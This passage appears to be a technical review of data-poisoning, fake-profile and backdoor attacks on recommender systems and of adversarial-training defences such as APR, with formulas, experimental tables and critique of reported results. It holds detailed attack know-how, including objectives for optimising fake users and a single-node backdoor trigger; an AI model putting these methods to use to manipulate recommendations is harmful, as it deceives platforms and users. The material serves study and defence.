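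These derivatives were a poor guide when computed over all users. Wang, Liu and Shen attribute this to noise from the yes-or-no links, the problem that Liu and colleagues analysed. The objective adds to the problem because the users least likely to see the target have the most influence on its first term. The slope of ln σ(y) is 1 − σ(y), which falls from 0.95 for a user whose σ(y) is 0.05 to 0.05 for a user whose σ(y) is 0.95.

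The remedy is a mask that leaves low-scoring users out of the sum. It keeps only users for whom σ(ŷ_ut) is at least 0.95, equivalent to a score ŷ_ut of about 2.94 or more. A small rise in score may be enough to bring the target into these users' lists. The mask determines whose lists the attack tries to change, but any user may still receive a voucher. In tests with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, higher thresholds made the attack markedly stronger.

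Wang, Liu and Shen took their targets from the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles of popularity, with 30 random items from each. They counted how many users had the target in their top 50 after the attack, leaving out those who had received a false link. For the least popular group on Gowalla, the averages were:

| How the attacker chooses users | 7 added links | 12 added links |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7 | 0.5 |
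| Most active users | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Users with the highest predicted score for the target | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| Masked attack | 41.4 | 117.6 |

These numbers are large for an obscure item, though small compared with Gowalla's 29,858 users. If every user gets a list of fifty, each of the 40,981 places appears in about 36 lists on average. Seven well-chosen links lifted an item that hardly anyone saw to slightly more than average exposure, and twelve gave it more than three times the average. On Yelp2018, 17 links put such an item into 61 lists, and 25 links put it into 141. The advantage over simpler methods was smaller for items of median popularity. With three added links on Gowalla, the masked attack reached 29 users, while choosing the links with the highest predicted scores reached 17.

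Recruiting the most active users had almost no effect, probably because LightGCN's degree weighting makes each link of a very active user count for less than a link of a user with a short history.

Retraining the model on the altered data weakened the attack. For the least popular targets and the smaller budget, the number of lists fell from 41 to 23 on Gowalla and from 61 to 23 on Yelp2018. Random links became more effective after retraining, rising from 0.7 lists to 8.8 on Gowalla. Training on a link from any user also raises the target's ranking, so choosing the users carefully makes less difference. For such items, frequent retraining from scratch would cut this attacker's gain to roughly half or less, though that is still more than any of the simpler methods achieved.

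The attacker in the main experiments could see the whole model and the whole graph. In the black-box tests, the attacked models were other versions of LightGCN with different numbers of layers and embedding lengths, so the tests show little about how well the attack would work on a different architecture. The budget also counts only links that are successfully created. A seller would have to identify the seven or twelve people behind the chosen accounts and get each of them to accept the offer.

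### Later attacks

Xu and colleagues listed attacks that can only register new users as an open problem, and much of the later research deals with them. Wang, Gao and colleagues cite one example, GSPAttack, which targets graph-based recommenders with a limited number of false interactions. They also note that attacking all users indiscriminately wastes fake accounts, which agrees with what the mask showed for links.

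*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one fake user, linked to all the target items. A generator trained beforehand designs this user so that the items reach a chosen group, and they reportedly reach at least half of it. Unlike the attack by Xu and colleagues, this one does not require access to a victim's history, but it has no effect until the platform adds the new account to its graph.

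Other recent work keeps the model fixed and leaves the links alone too. *Band Together* (2026) studies recommenders that also use product images and text. Its attacker slightly alters the embeddings computed from these for one target item, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{u} \sigma(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uK}),$$

where ŷ_uK is the score of the last item that still makes it into user u's list and N_p is the number of users in the sum. The slope of σ is steepest when the target is level with that item and almost flat when it is far below. The objective therefore concentrates on users whose lists are within reach, which Wang, Liu and Shen had to enforce with a cut-off. The attack in *Band Together* has full access to the model because its purpose is to supply a defence with worst-case examples for training.

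## Adding fake users to the training data

An attacker who registers fake accounts has to choose their clicks before the platform retrains its model, so the attacker's optimisation has the platform's training inside it. Let R^r hold the real users' interactions, R^f the fake users' interactions, and θ the values the model learns. The attacker solves

$$\min_{R^f}\; L_{atk}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{rec}(\theta;\, R^r, R^f)$$

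with at most m fake users and at most n clicks for each. The training loss L_rec could be BPR with weight decay. The attack loss L_atk falls when real users' scores for the target items rise compared with their scores for everything else. For a set T of target items, Xie and colleagues use

$$L_{atk} = -\sum_{u}\sum_{t \in T} \ln \frac{e^{\hat y_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat y_{ui}}}$$

where u runs over the real users. A platform that adds regularisation changes L_rec, so the same false clicks lead to a different θ*.

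### Why attackers settle for approximations

Clicks are yes-or-no choices, and there are too many combinations to try them all. In the version of MovieLens-1M that Xie and colleagues use, 60 fake users with 38 clicks each can choose from 3,232 films in more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways. Attackers therefore usually let each fake click take a fractional value during optimisation, then keep the n largest values for each fake user and set the rest to zero.

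The derivative of the attack loss also has to pass through the training run. For a single training step from θ₀ to θ₁ with step size η, the derivative for one fake click r is

$$\frac{\partial L_{atk}(\theta_1)}{\partial r} = -\eta\; \nabla L_{atk}(\theta_1) \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial r} \nabla L_{rec}(\theta_0)$$

A click helps the attacker if it makes the training step move θ in a direction that lowers L_atk. Over a full run, the click influences every step, and each step starts from values of θ that earlier steps have altered, so an exact derivative has to account for every step.

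Finally, the attacker usually has to run this calculation on a surrogate, and the fake users may work less well on the real system.

### Fake profiles for a random walk

The random-walk recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked avoids the second difficulty because it has no trained parameters. Write c for the restart probability, Q for the matrix of transition probabilities, and s_u for a vector with a 1 at user u and 0 elsewhere. The stationary probabilities p_u then satisfy a system of linear equations, and so does their derivative with respect to a fake rating w:

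$$p_u = (1-c)\,Q\,p_u + c\,s_u, \qquad \frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w} = (1-c)\Big(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}\,p_u + Q\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w}\Big)$$

The attacker can solve both by repeated multiplication.

Like a rank, the hit ratio changes only in jumps, so Fang and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss. For a fake user with ratings w, they minimise

$$F(w) = \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_u \sum_{i \in L_u} g(p_{ui} - p_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

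where L_u is user u's current list and t is the target. The second term falls as the target overtakes the items in the list. The first term keeps most ratings close to zero, since each fake user may rate only a few items.

The attacker builds the fake users one at a time, taking account of those already added. Each fake user gives the target item the highest possible rating and also rates n filler items, which are the items with the largest weights. The attacker draws each filler item's rating from a normal distribution fitted to that item's genuine ratings.

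Fang and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users, and on Amazon Instant Video, which has 5,073. Each fake user rated ten filler items. With fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones, the target's hit ratio in lists of ten was as follows (in per cent):

| Dataset and target | No attack | Best of four simpler attacks | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random item | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
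| MovieLens 100K, unpopular item | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Amazon Instant Video, random item | 0.19 | 3.97 | 6.25 |
| Amazon Instant Video, unpopular item | 0.01 | 3.23 | 5.76 |

Fang and colleagues highlight a rise of about 580 times for unpopular videos. The rise is this large mostly because the starting value was tiny, and the optimised attack did less than twice as well as the best simpler one. An average video in this dataset has 4.5 ratings, so 51 fake users who all rate the target make it one of the better-known items, whatever else they rate. With 5 per cent fake users, the optimised attack's advantage for unpopular videos was smaller still, at 28.5 per cent against 25.8 per cent for the best simpler attack.

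The choice of filler items mattered even less when Fang and colleagues used the same fake users to attack a matrix factorisation recommender, which learns embeddings without passing messages. On Amazon Instant Video, the hit ratio rose from 0.01 to 41.6 per cent with the optimised profiles and to 41.4 per cent with random ones. On MovieLens, it rose from 1.04 to about 1.25 per cent with either.

They also trained a classifier to recognise fake users from their ratings. Removing the users it flagged cut the hit ratio for random videos from 6.25 to 1.97 per cent, but the classifier also flagged about 7 per cent of genuine users. The study measured only hit ratios, not the effect on overall accuracy.

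### How one fake user reaches strangers

In a model with message passing, a fake user can change recommendations for people who share no items with it. Suppose a fake user clicks on the cookbook from the earlier example and on a new target book that has no other readers. Ana has clicked on neither. The shortest path from her to the target has five edges and runs through the atlas, Ben, the cookbook and the fake user.

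A three-layer LightGCN collects vectors from at most three edges away, but the score compares Ana's vector with the target's, and each of them reaches out three edges. Before the layers are averaged, Ana's vector contains 0.25 parts of Ben's starting vector and 0.125 parts of the cookbook's. The target's vector contains 0.18 parts of Ben's and 0.35 parts of the cookbook's. Their inner product therefore includes

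$$\frac{1}{16}\Big(0.044\,\lVert e^{(0)}_{\text{Ben}} \rVert^2 + 0.044\,\lVert e^{(0)}_{\text{cookbook}} \rVert^2\Big)$$

and both of these terms are positive. Without the fake user, the target has no edges at all, and its vector has no part in common with Ana's. In general, a model with K layers can connect a user and an item up to 2K edges apart.

Training spreads the effect further. Each node's final vector is a weighted sum of starting vectors, so a training step that raises the target's score for the fake user also adjusts the starting vector of every node within three edges of the fake user or the target. These nodes include Ben and the atlas, whose starting vectors contribute to Ana's final vector.

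The influence extends to many people, but its effect on each is usually small because the degree weights shrink it at every edge. According to *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, this spread is why large numbers of fake users damage recommendations unrelated to the attack.

### From the surrogate to other models

Tang, Wen and Wang published RevAdv, a widely used attack on learned models, in 2020. It optimises the fake users' clicks using derivatives computed through the surrogate model's training. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier attacks computed these derivatives inaccurately, and RevAdv's main contribution was computing them more accurately.

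However, even an accurate derivative is calculated for the surrogate, and the victim may be a different model. Xie and colleagues tested RevAdv on MovieLens-1M using WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, as the surrogate. When the victim was also WRMF, the hit ratio in lists of ten recommendations rose by 32 per cent compared with the unattacked model. It rose by 22 per cent for LightGCN, 18 per cent for SGL, and 16 per cent for matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss.

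With LightGCN, a graph-based model, as the surrogate, RevAdv did better against LightGCN itself but worse against both matrix factorisation models. Xie and colleagues think this is because the fake users are fitted too closely to distant connections that only the graph model uses.

### Sharpness-Aware Poisoning

Xie and colleagues' own attack, SharpAP, tries to make fake users work on a range of models close to the surrogate. It adds a third optimisation between the other two:

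$$\min_{R^f}\; \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; L_{atk}(\theta^* + \Delta)$$

After training the surrogate on the current data, the attacker looks for the small change Δ in its parameters that harms the attack most. SharpAP finds Δ by taking one step of length ε in the direction that increases the attack loss fastest. The attacker then improves the fake clicks against the altered surrogate. Finding Δ adds little computation. On MovieLens-1M, a run took 483 seconds instead of 465.

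The method favours fake users whose effect changes little when the model changes. Suppose one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, and the loss rises by 4 for every unit the parameters move in the worst direction. A second set gives a loss of 1.2, but that loss rises by only 1 per unit. If the victim model's parameters are half a unit away from the surrogate's, the loss could reach 3.0 with the first set but 1.7 with the second. The second set is in a flatter part of the loss, so an attacker who does not know the victim model should prefer it.

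Xie and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the attack loss for a victim with parameters θᵛ:

$$L_{atk}(\theta^v) \le L_{atk}(\theta^*) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla L_{atk}(\theta^*) \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}L\varepsilon^2$$

Here L limits how quickly the slope can change. The limit holds only if the victim's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's, which is unlikely for two separately trained models. For example, rotating all of a model's embeddings together leaves every score unchanged but can move the parameters far. The formula is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee, and the evidence for SharpAP comes from its experiments.

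In these experiments, fake users made up 1 per cent of the real ones, and each had as many clicks as an average real user. The attacker promoted five random items at once, and a hit means that at least one of them appeared in a user's list of twenty. The surrogate was WRMF. The table shows the hit ratios in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Victim | MovieLens-1M: no attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP | Gowalla: no attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
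|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 2.13 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.62 |

On MovieLens-1M, SharpAP improved little on RevAdv when the victim was the same type of model as the surrogate, but its hit ratio was about 30 per cent higher than RevAdv's on BPR and LightGCN. The 48 per cent gain on BPR that Xie and colleagues highlight is relative to the unattacked model. RevAdv's gain on LightGCN was about as large as the variation between unattacked runs, while SharpAP's was clearly larger. SharpAP also improved four other attacks, including CLeaR, which targets contrastive recommenders such as the LightGCN variants SGL and SimGCL.

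In the attack on LightGCN, the 60 fake users on MovieLens-1M put a target into the lists of about 135 more people. The same percentage of fake users had far less effect on Amazon-Book, which has 52,643 users and 91,599 items. LightGCN's hit ratio there rose from 0.158 to 0.188 per cent, which means that 526 fake users with 57 clicks each put the target into the lists of about 16 more people. In a larger catalogue, the target competes with more items for each place in a list.

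The target item's popularity also made a large difference. In a separate test on MovieLens-1M, SharpAP raised LightGCN's hit ratio from 8.13 to 13.26 per cent for targets among the most popular fifth of items, but only from 0.46 to 0.88 per cent for the rest. Giving each fake user more clicks strengthened the attack up to a point, after which the extra items diluted its effect. Fang and colleagues had seen a similar decline on MovieLens 100K.

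Xie and colleagues also attacked three defended versions of LightGCN on MovieLens-1M. PCA tries to find and remove fake users, APT adds protective fake users, and PamaCF trains against embedding perturbations whose size varies between users. In top-ten recommendation lists, SharpAP's hit ratio was 2.59 per cent without a defence, 2.41 with PCA, 2.53 with APT and 2.16 with PamaCF. RevAdv, an older attack, reached 1.86 per cent against the undefended model, less than SharpAP achieved against any of the defences.

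The test has no unattacked baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack's gain each defence removed. If the 22 per cent rise for RevAdv comes from the same runs, the baseline would be about 1.5 per cent, and PamaCF would have removed roughly 40 per cent of SharpAP's gain. The experiments also do not measure recommendation quality for ordinary items, either under attack or with the defences in place.

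### Promotion through another item

*IndirectAD* tests whether a promotion attack can work with a tenth of this budget or less. Its fake users promote two items, the target and a trigger item that is easier to get into people's recommendation lists. Because the same fake users click on both, the model learns to associate them, and the target benefits from the trigger's popularity. In the example with Ana, the cookbook could be the trigger, since it is already connected to her through Ben.

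To choose the trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate item and picks the item whose attack loss falls most. The main optimisation then weights the target's loss and the trigger's loss equally. The attacker uses a WRMF surrogate and data from half of the users, while the victim trains on the whole dataset.

On a set of Amazon book interactions with 21,965 users, the attacker aimed at a group with similar tastes, none of whom had the target item in their top twenty recommendations before the attack. Ten fake users raised the item's hit ratio in this group to 1.14 per cent on WRMF and to 0.76 per cent on the autoencoders ItemAE and Mult-VAE. RevAdv, with the same budget, left it at zero on WRMF. A separate test used a simpler rule for choosing the trigger, picking the item that the group ranks highest relative to other users. The hit ratio then reached 0.53 per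 cent, so the indirect route helps even with a less suitable trigger.

These percentages represent very few people. In the main experiment, the target group's hit ratios are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the group had 1,050 users. If so, a ratio of 1.14 per cent means twelve people, and the 0.38 per cent achieved with five fake users means four. The attack was weaker when it targeted a random third of all users, with a hit ratio of 0.40 per cent on WRMF for the larger budget.

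The MovieLens-1M results are even less certain. The two budgets allowed only three fake users and one fake user. For Mult-VAE, the unattacked hit ratio was 6.41 per cent in one set of runs and 7.04 per cent in the other. This difference is larger than the attack's gain in either set. The evidence for very small budgets therefore comes mainly from the other datasets, where the target's hit ratio started at or near zero.

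The paired clicks can make fake users easier to detect. *IndirectAD* includes a simple detector that scores users by how often the items in their histories occur together. The detector's AUC was 0.72 when every fake user had clicked on both items, compared with 0.60 for RevAdv's fake users (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). The paper suggests that platforms watch for sudden increases in how often two items occur together, especially when one of them is little known.

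The paper reports only the target's exposure and rank, not overall accuracy. Message passing would carry influence along the path from the target through the fake user to the trigger, but how well the attack works on LightGCN has not yet been tested.

### One fake user and a hidden trigger

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack that adds only one fake user to the graph. The attack uses a backdoor, a response that the attacker builds into a model during training and activates later. A small neural network generates the fake user's vector from the average vector of the target items. Linking this user to the target items activates the backdoor.

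The joint training loss shows what else the attack needs:

$$L = \alpha L_{trigger} + \beta L_{limit} + \gamma L_{rec}$$

L_trigger rewards the model for ranking the targets above competing items when the fake user is present. L_limit keeps the group's usual items in their normal positions, and L_rec is the ordinary BPR loss. The first two terms serve only the attacker. Someone who only opens an account cannot add them to the platform's training or choose the account's vector directly. The attack is therefore better suited to a supplier or insider who trains the model than to a seller with a fake account.

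With that access, the attack has large effects. The paper reports tests with LightGCN on Gowalla, Amazon, Yelp and MovieLens data, in which the attacker promoted twenty items. On every dataset, at least 99 per cent of the chosen users were counted as successfully attacked. The promoted items filled, on average, between 71 per cent of those users' top ten places on Yelp and 92 per cent on Gowalla. On the clean graphs, the items' exposure was between 4 and 15 per cent.

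The paper says that overall recommendation quality fell by no more than 5 per cent. Its hit ratios for genuine items in lists of twenty are:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Model with the backdoor, before activation | After activation | Total relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 5% |
| Gowalla | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 6% |
| Amazon | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 15% |
| MovieLens | 0.761 | 0.748 | 0.732 | 4% |

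The first two columns come from a table with no named measure, so the comparison assumes that they use the same measure as the third. If they do, the claim holds in percentage points but not as a relative change, and an operator would probably notice the loss on Amazon. An average is also a poor measure of the effect on people in the target group, who lose most of the top ten places in their lists to promoted items.

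Older attacks reduced recommendation quality more in the same comparison. AutoAttack, which used 10 per cent fake users, reached 87 per cent of the chosen users on Gowalla but left the hit ratio for genuine items at 0.372. Adding a separate trigger for every target also reduced quality substantially, which the paper attributes to false information spreading through message passing.

### Profiles from latent diffusion

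Another approach generates fake users instead of optimising their clicks through repeated retraining. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The attacker can see part of the interaction data but not the platform's model, and adds about one fake user for every 100 real ones. Each fake user has no more interactions than the average real user.

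The attacker first trains a recommender such as LightGCN on a random quarter of the interactions to obtain embeddings. The diffusion model then learns from the embeddings of active genuine users. In training, it receives an embedding z₀ mixed with random noise ξ,

$$z_s = \sqrt{a_s}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_s}\; \xi$$

where a_s falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number s rises. The model learns to predict the noise, so that it can later start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a plausible new user vector remains.

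Two other vectors guide each step. The target item's embedding steers the new user towards the target, and the embedding of a real user who interacted with that item steers the new user towards the tastes of the item's audience. Qiao and colleagues say that an earlier diffusion attack, ToDA, used only the target's embedding and produced fake users who clustered unnaturally around it. Qiao and colleagues add a regularisation term to the generator's training that spreads the generated users out. The last stage turns each generated user's vector into a list of interactions, with a Poisson distribution controlling the list's length.

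Qiao and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and five recommenders, and report that it promoted targets more strongly than earlier attacks and was harder to detect. They say it needs no surrogate because it does not optimise the fake users against a model's training. But the recommender that supplies the embeddings has a similar role, since the attack relies on the platform's model arranging users and items in much the same way.

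## Adversarial training of the embeddings

SharpAP designs fake users to work despite the worst small change in a surrogate's parameters. A platform can defend its own model in a similar way through adversarial training, in which each step finds the most damaging small perturbation and adjusts the model to perform well despite it. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, called APR, for recommenders that learn to rank. By 2021, more than 15 papers had built on it, according to *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021).

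Adversarial training of image classifiers involves perturbing the pixels. A recommender's input is the identity of a user or an item, and changing it gives a different user or item, so He et al. perturbed the embeddings instead. They used matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss on data from Yelp, Pinterest and Gowalla.

On Gowalla, random perturbations of length 0.4 lowered NDCG@100 by 1.6 per cent, while perturbations in the worst direction lowered it by 21.2 per cent. At length 1, perturbations in the worst direction lowered NDCG by 55.4 per cent, but the model's accuracy on its training pairs fell by only 5.1 per cent. He et al. took this as a sign of overfitting. They wanted a model that generalises better, and described research on fake profiles as "orthogonal" to their own.

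### The training loop

APR adds a second copy of the BPR loss L, calculated at perturbed embeddings:

$$L_{APR}(E) = L(E) + \mu\, L(E + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert \Delta_v \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(E + \Delta)$$

E is the table of embeddings, μ sets the weight of the second copy, and the limit ε applies to each user's and each item's vector separately. Finding the exact worst Δ is intractable, so APR takes a single step along the gradient:

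$$\Delta_v = \varepsilon\, \frac{g_v}{\lVert g_v \rVert}, \qquad g_v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v}$$

Training starts with ordinary BPR (1,000 passes through the data in the original experiments), because the perturbations are only useful once the model begins to overfit. Each later step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of triples and compute the gradient of the loss for every user and item in it.
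2. Shift each of these vectors by ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the loss again at the shifted vectors.
4. Update the original embeddings using both losses, with Δ held fixed, and discard Δ.

He and colleagues give no training times, but the extra computation can be roughly estimated from the training steps. An APR step computes two gradients instead of one, since the first can be used for both the ordinary loss and the perturbation. This about doubles the work per step for matrix factorisation. For LightGCN, the platform can run message passing once for both losses if it perturbs the final embeddings, but has to run it twice if it perturbs the starting embeddings. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) aims to provide the benefits of APR without the extra computation.

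### Why this is regularisation

For a short perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(E+\Delta) \approx L(E) + \sum_v g_v \cdot \Delta_v$$

Each term of the sum is largest when Δ_v has length ε and points along g_v, and it then equals ε‖g_v‖. Substituting this into the APR loss gives

$$L_{APR}(E) \approx (1+\mu)\,L(E) + \mu\,\varepsilon \sum_v \lVert g_v \rVert$$

To first order, APR is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the gradient, so it favours embeddings around which the loss is flat. Holding Δ fixed in step 4 doesn't change this, because the second loss still has the same derivative, to first order, as L + ε Σ‖g_v‖.

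A single BPR triple shows which embeddings the penalty affects. Let x = e_u · (e_i − e_j) be the amount by which user u's own item i outscores the other item j. The loss is −ln σ(x), and its gradients are

$$g_u = -(1-\sigma(x))(e_i - e_j), \qquad g_i = -(1-\sigma(x))\,e_u, \qquad g_j = (1-\sigma(x))\,e_u$$

so the penalty for this triple, before multiplying by μ, is

$$\varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(x))\,\big(\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert + 2\lVert e_u \rVert\big)$$

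The penalty depends on the length of the user's vector and the distance between the two items, but not on the items' own lengths, so moving both items by the same amount at right angles to e_u does not change the penalty. The factor 1 − σ(x) is close to zero for a triple that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and close to one for a triple it gets badly wrong.

Weight decay shrinks all embeddings, whereas the APR penalty favours longer embeddings when the model ranks two items correctly and shorter ones when it doesn't. Suppose e_u and e_i − e_j are both (1, 0), so that x = 1 and the penalty is 0.81ε. Doubling all the embeddings raises x to 4 and cuts the penalty to 0.11ε. If the model ranks the two items in the wrong order, with x = −1, doubling the embeddings raises the penalty from 2.19ε to 5.89ε.

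The formula is an approximation, and its accuracy varies. With ε = 0.5, the perturbation in the first example lowers x from 1 to 0 and raises the loss by 0.38, close to the predicted 0.40. After the doubling, the perturbation lowers x from 4 to 1.5 and raises the loss by 0.18, more than three times the predicted 0.05.

### Results against a single step

He and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and μ to 1. They then perturbed the trained models with the same one-step method that APR uses in training. The table gives NDCG@100 without a perturbation and the relative fall under two perturbation lengths:

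| Dataset | Clean NDCG: BPR | Clean NDCG: APR | Fall at ε = 0.5: BPR | APR | Fall at ε = 2: BPR | APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.0420 | 0.0465 | 22.1% | 4.7% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | 0.0886 | 0.0938 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 55.7% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | 0.1878 | 0.2212 | 26.3% | 2.9% | 78.0% | 29.2% |

Clean accuracy improved on all three datasets, by 11.2 per cent on average across all measures. Another 1,000 passes of ordinary BPR brought little improvement, so the gain did not come from longer training. The gain was larger for models with longer vectors, which overfit more easily. These results made APR attractive, since adversarial training of image classifiers often lowers accuracy on clean images. However, accuracy dropped sharply when He and colleagues set ε well above 1.

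They also found that APR made the embeddings longer, whereas weight decay made them shorter. Longer embeddings withstand a perturbation of the same size ε better, so some of the protection in the table probably comes from length alone. Length cannot explain the gain in clean accuracy, because scaling the embeddings does not change the rankings.

### Repeated steps

A model trained against one-step perturbations may still be vulnerable to perturbations built over several steps. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, using two methods from image recognition that recompute the gradient at each step. The Basic Iterative Method starts from the unperturbed embeddings, while Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) starts from a random point nearby. The two attacks were about equally effective.

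The table shows NDCG@10 for matrix factorisation with ε = 0.5. The last column is an average over different numbers of PGD steps.

| Dataset and training | No perturbation | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| LastFM, APR | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| MovieLens-1M, APR | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

On LastFM, a single-step perturbation reduced the APR model's NDCG by 11 per cent, and repeated steps reduced it by 57 per cent. On MovieLens-1M, repeated steps halved it. APR still helped, because the unprotected model lost 95 per cent of its NDCG on LastFM and its recommendations were close to random. But the small losses that He and colleagues reported apply only to the kind of perturbation used in training.

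Anelli and colleagues also report that repeated steps do as much damage with ε = 0.1 as a single step does with ε = 0.5. This comparison overstates the advantage of repetition. Each repeated step has length ε/4, and the limit ε applies to each of a vector's 64 numbers rather than to its overall length. After 25 steps with ε = 0.1, the perturbation can be up to 6.25ε = 0.625 long, while the single step with ε = 0.5 has length 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that APR models fail under stronger perturbations, but not how much of the damage comes from a better direction and how much from greater length.

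In subsets of MovieLens-1M, PGD harmed the unprotected model more when the data were sparser, cutting its NDCG by 44 per cent when 5 per cent of the interaction matrix was filled and by 29 per cent when 14 per cent was filled. The APR model's drop in NDCG depended much less on density.

A platform could train against repeated steps as well, but 25 steps would need about 26 gradients per batch instead of two.

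### From embeddings to fake users

Anelli and colleagues see their perturbations as a test for instability that might appear when new users or products enter the system, not as a simulation of an intruder editing the model's parameters. Fake users are also new users, which is the basis for treating APR as a defence against poisoning. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2024) argues that poisoning attacks work mainly by changing the learned embeddings. If so, a model whose rankings barely change when its embeddings shift should resist false data from any attack.

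Zhang and colleagues support this with proofs for a simplified system with a single item, which each user either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). User vectors come from a normal distribution centred on r times a common vector, and the item's vector is the average of the user vectors, each multiplied by that user's rating. The system predicts a like if the inner product of the user and item vectors is positive. They prove that, after the same ordinary training, one pass of adversarial training gives a lower probability of error than one more ordinary pass. This holds with or without fake users, if ε is not too large and the users' tastes are clear enough relative to the noise.

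These proofs give limited support to APR as a defence. The limits that Zhang and colleagues derive for the error removed in one pass grow with the factor

$$\frac{1+\mu}{1 - \eta\mu\varepsilon/\lVert e_u \rVert}$$

where η is the step size. As ε approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 + μ, although there is then hardly any perturbation left. Part of the proven advantage therefore comes from counting the loss more than once, which has the same effect as taking larger steps. The proofs also concern the probability of a wrong prediction for a genuine user. Zhang and colleagues say that promotion attacks inevitably raise this error, but the rise can be very small even when the promotion succeeds.

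The argument has further gaps because of how poisoning works. A survey by Zhang and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, defines robustness by comparing a model trained on clean data with one trained on altered data. APR assumes that the data are correct and that the embeddings are perturbed afterwards. When the data contain fake users, both copies of the BPR loss include their triples, so APR also trains the model to keep ranking the target item highly for those users under perturbation. The factor 1 − σ(x) gives these triples extra weight while the model fits them poorly.

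The shift may also be much larger than ε, especially for items with few ratings. In the attack by Fang and colleagues on Amazon Instant Video, 51 fake users rated a target, while an average video had 4.5 ratings. If an item's vector were the plain mean of its users' vectors, the attack would move a target with 4.5 genuine ratings 92 per cent of the way from the mean of its genuine users to the mean of the fake ones. An item with 400 genuine ratings would move 11 per cent of the way. APR uses the same ε for every vector, which may be far too small for the target and needlessly large for most other items.

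A promotion attack also concentrates its effect on very few items, while APR perturbs every vector in the batch to raise the total loss. Few training examples teach the model to rank any particular target low. The version of Gowalla used for LightGCN, for example, has about 25 interactions per place. If each training pass draws one triple per interaction, a given place is the item that should score lower in only about 25 triples, although it should stay out of nearly 30,000 users' lists.

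APR protects against some fake-user attacks much better than others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on LightGCN, it greatly weakened attacks whose fake users click on random or very popular items along with the target. It did little against DP and RevAdv, which optimise the fake profiles and are the attacks a skilled opponent would choose. PamaCF, a later version of APR, did best of the three defences tested against SharpAP.

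In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, Merra (2021) tests attacks that alter the product photographs a trained recommender uses to compute its scores. Merra compares VBPR, a matrix factorisation model that also uses photographs, to AMR, the same model trained using APR. On Pinterest, one white-box attack raised the scores of the targeted items by an average of 1.91 for VBPR and 1.31 for AMR. On a dataset of men's clothing from Amazon, the same attack raised them by 2.22 for VBPR and 2.24 for AMR, so APR gave no protection there.

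AMR was also less accurate than VBPR on clean data. Its Recall@20 was 0.030 on Pinterest, compared with 0.060 for VBPR, and 0.008 on the clothing data, compared with 0.014. Merra trained AMR with ε = 1, twice the value that He and colleagues recommend for matrix factorisation, which may explain some of the loss. A platform therefore cannot count on the gain in clean accuracy from the original experiments if it uses a different model or setting.

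### A tilt towards popular items

APR can make recommendations less varied even when it improves accuracy. Anelli and colleagues (2021) trace this to how BPR draws its triples. BPR takes the preferred item i from recorded interactions, so it often picks popular items, and draws the other item j uniformly from the whole catalogue.

The Amazon dataset has 3,915 users and 2,549 items, and the most popular fifth of the items receive 57 per cent of the interactions. In training pairs, an item in this group is the preferred one 2.9 times as often as an average item, while each remaining item is preferred 0.53 times as often on average. Popular and less popular items are equally likely to be the item that should score lower. If all updates were equally strong, training would on balance raise the scores of popular items and lower those of the rest.

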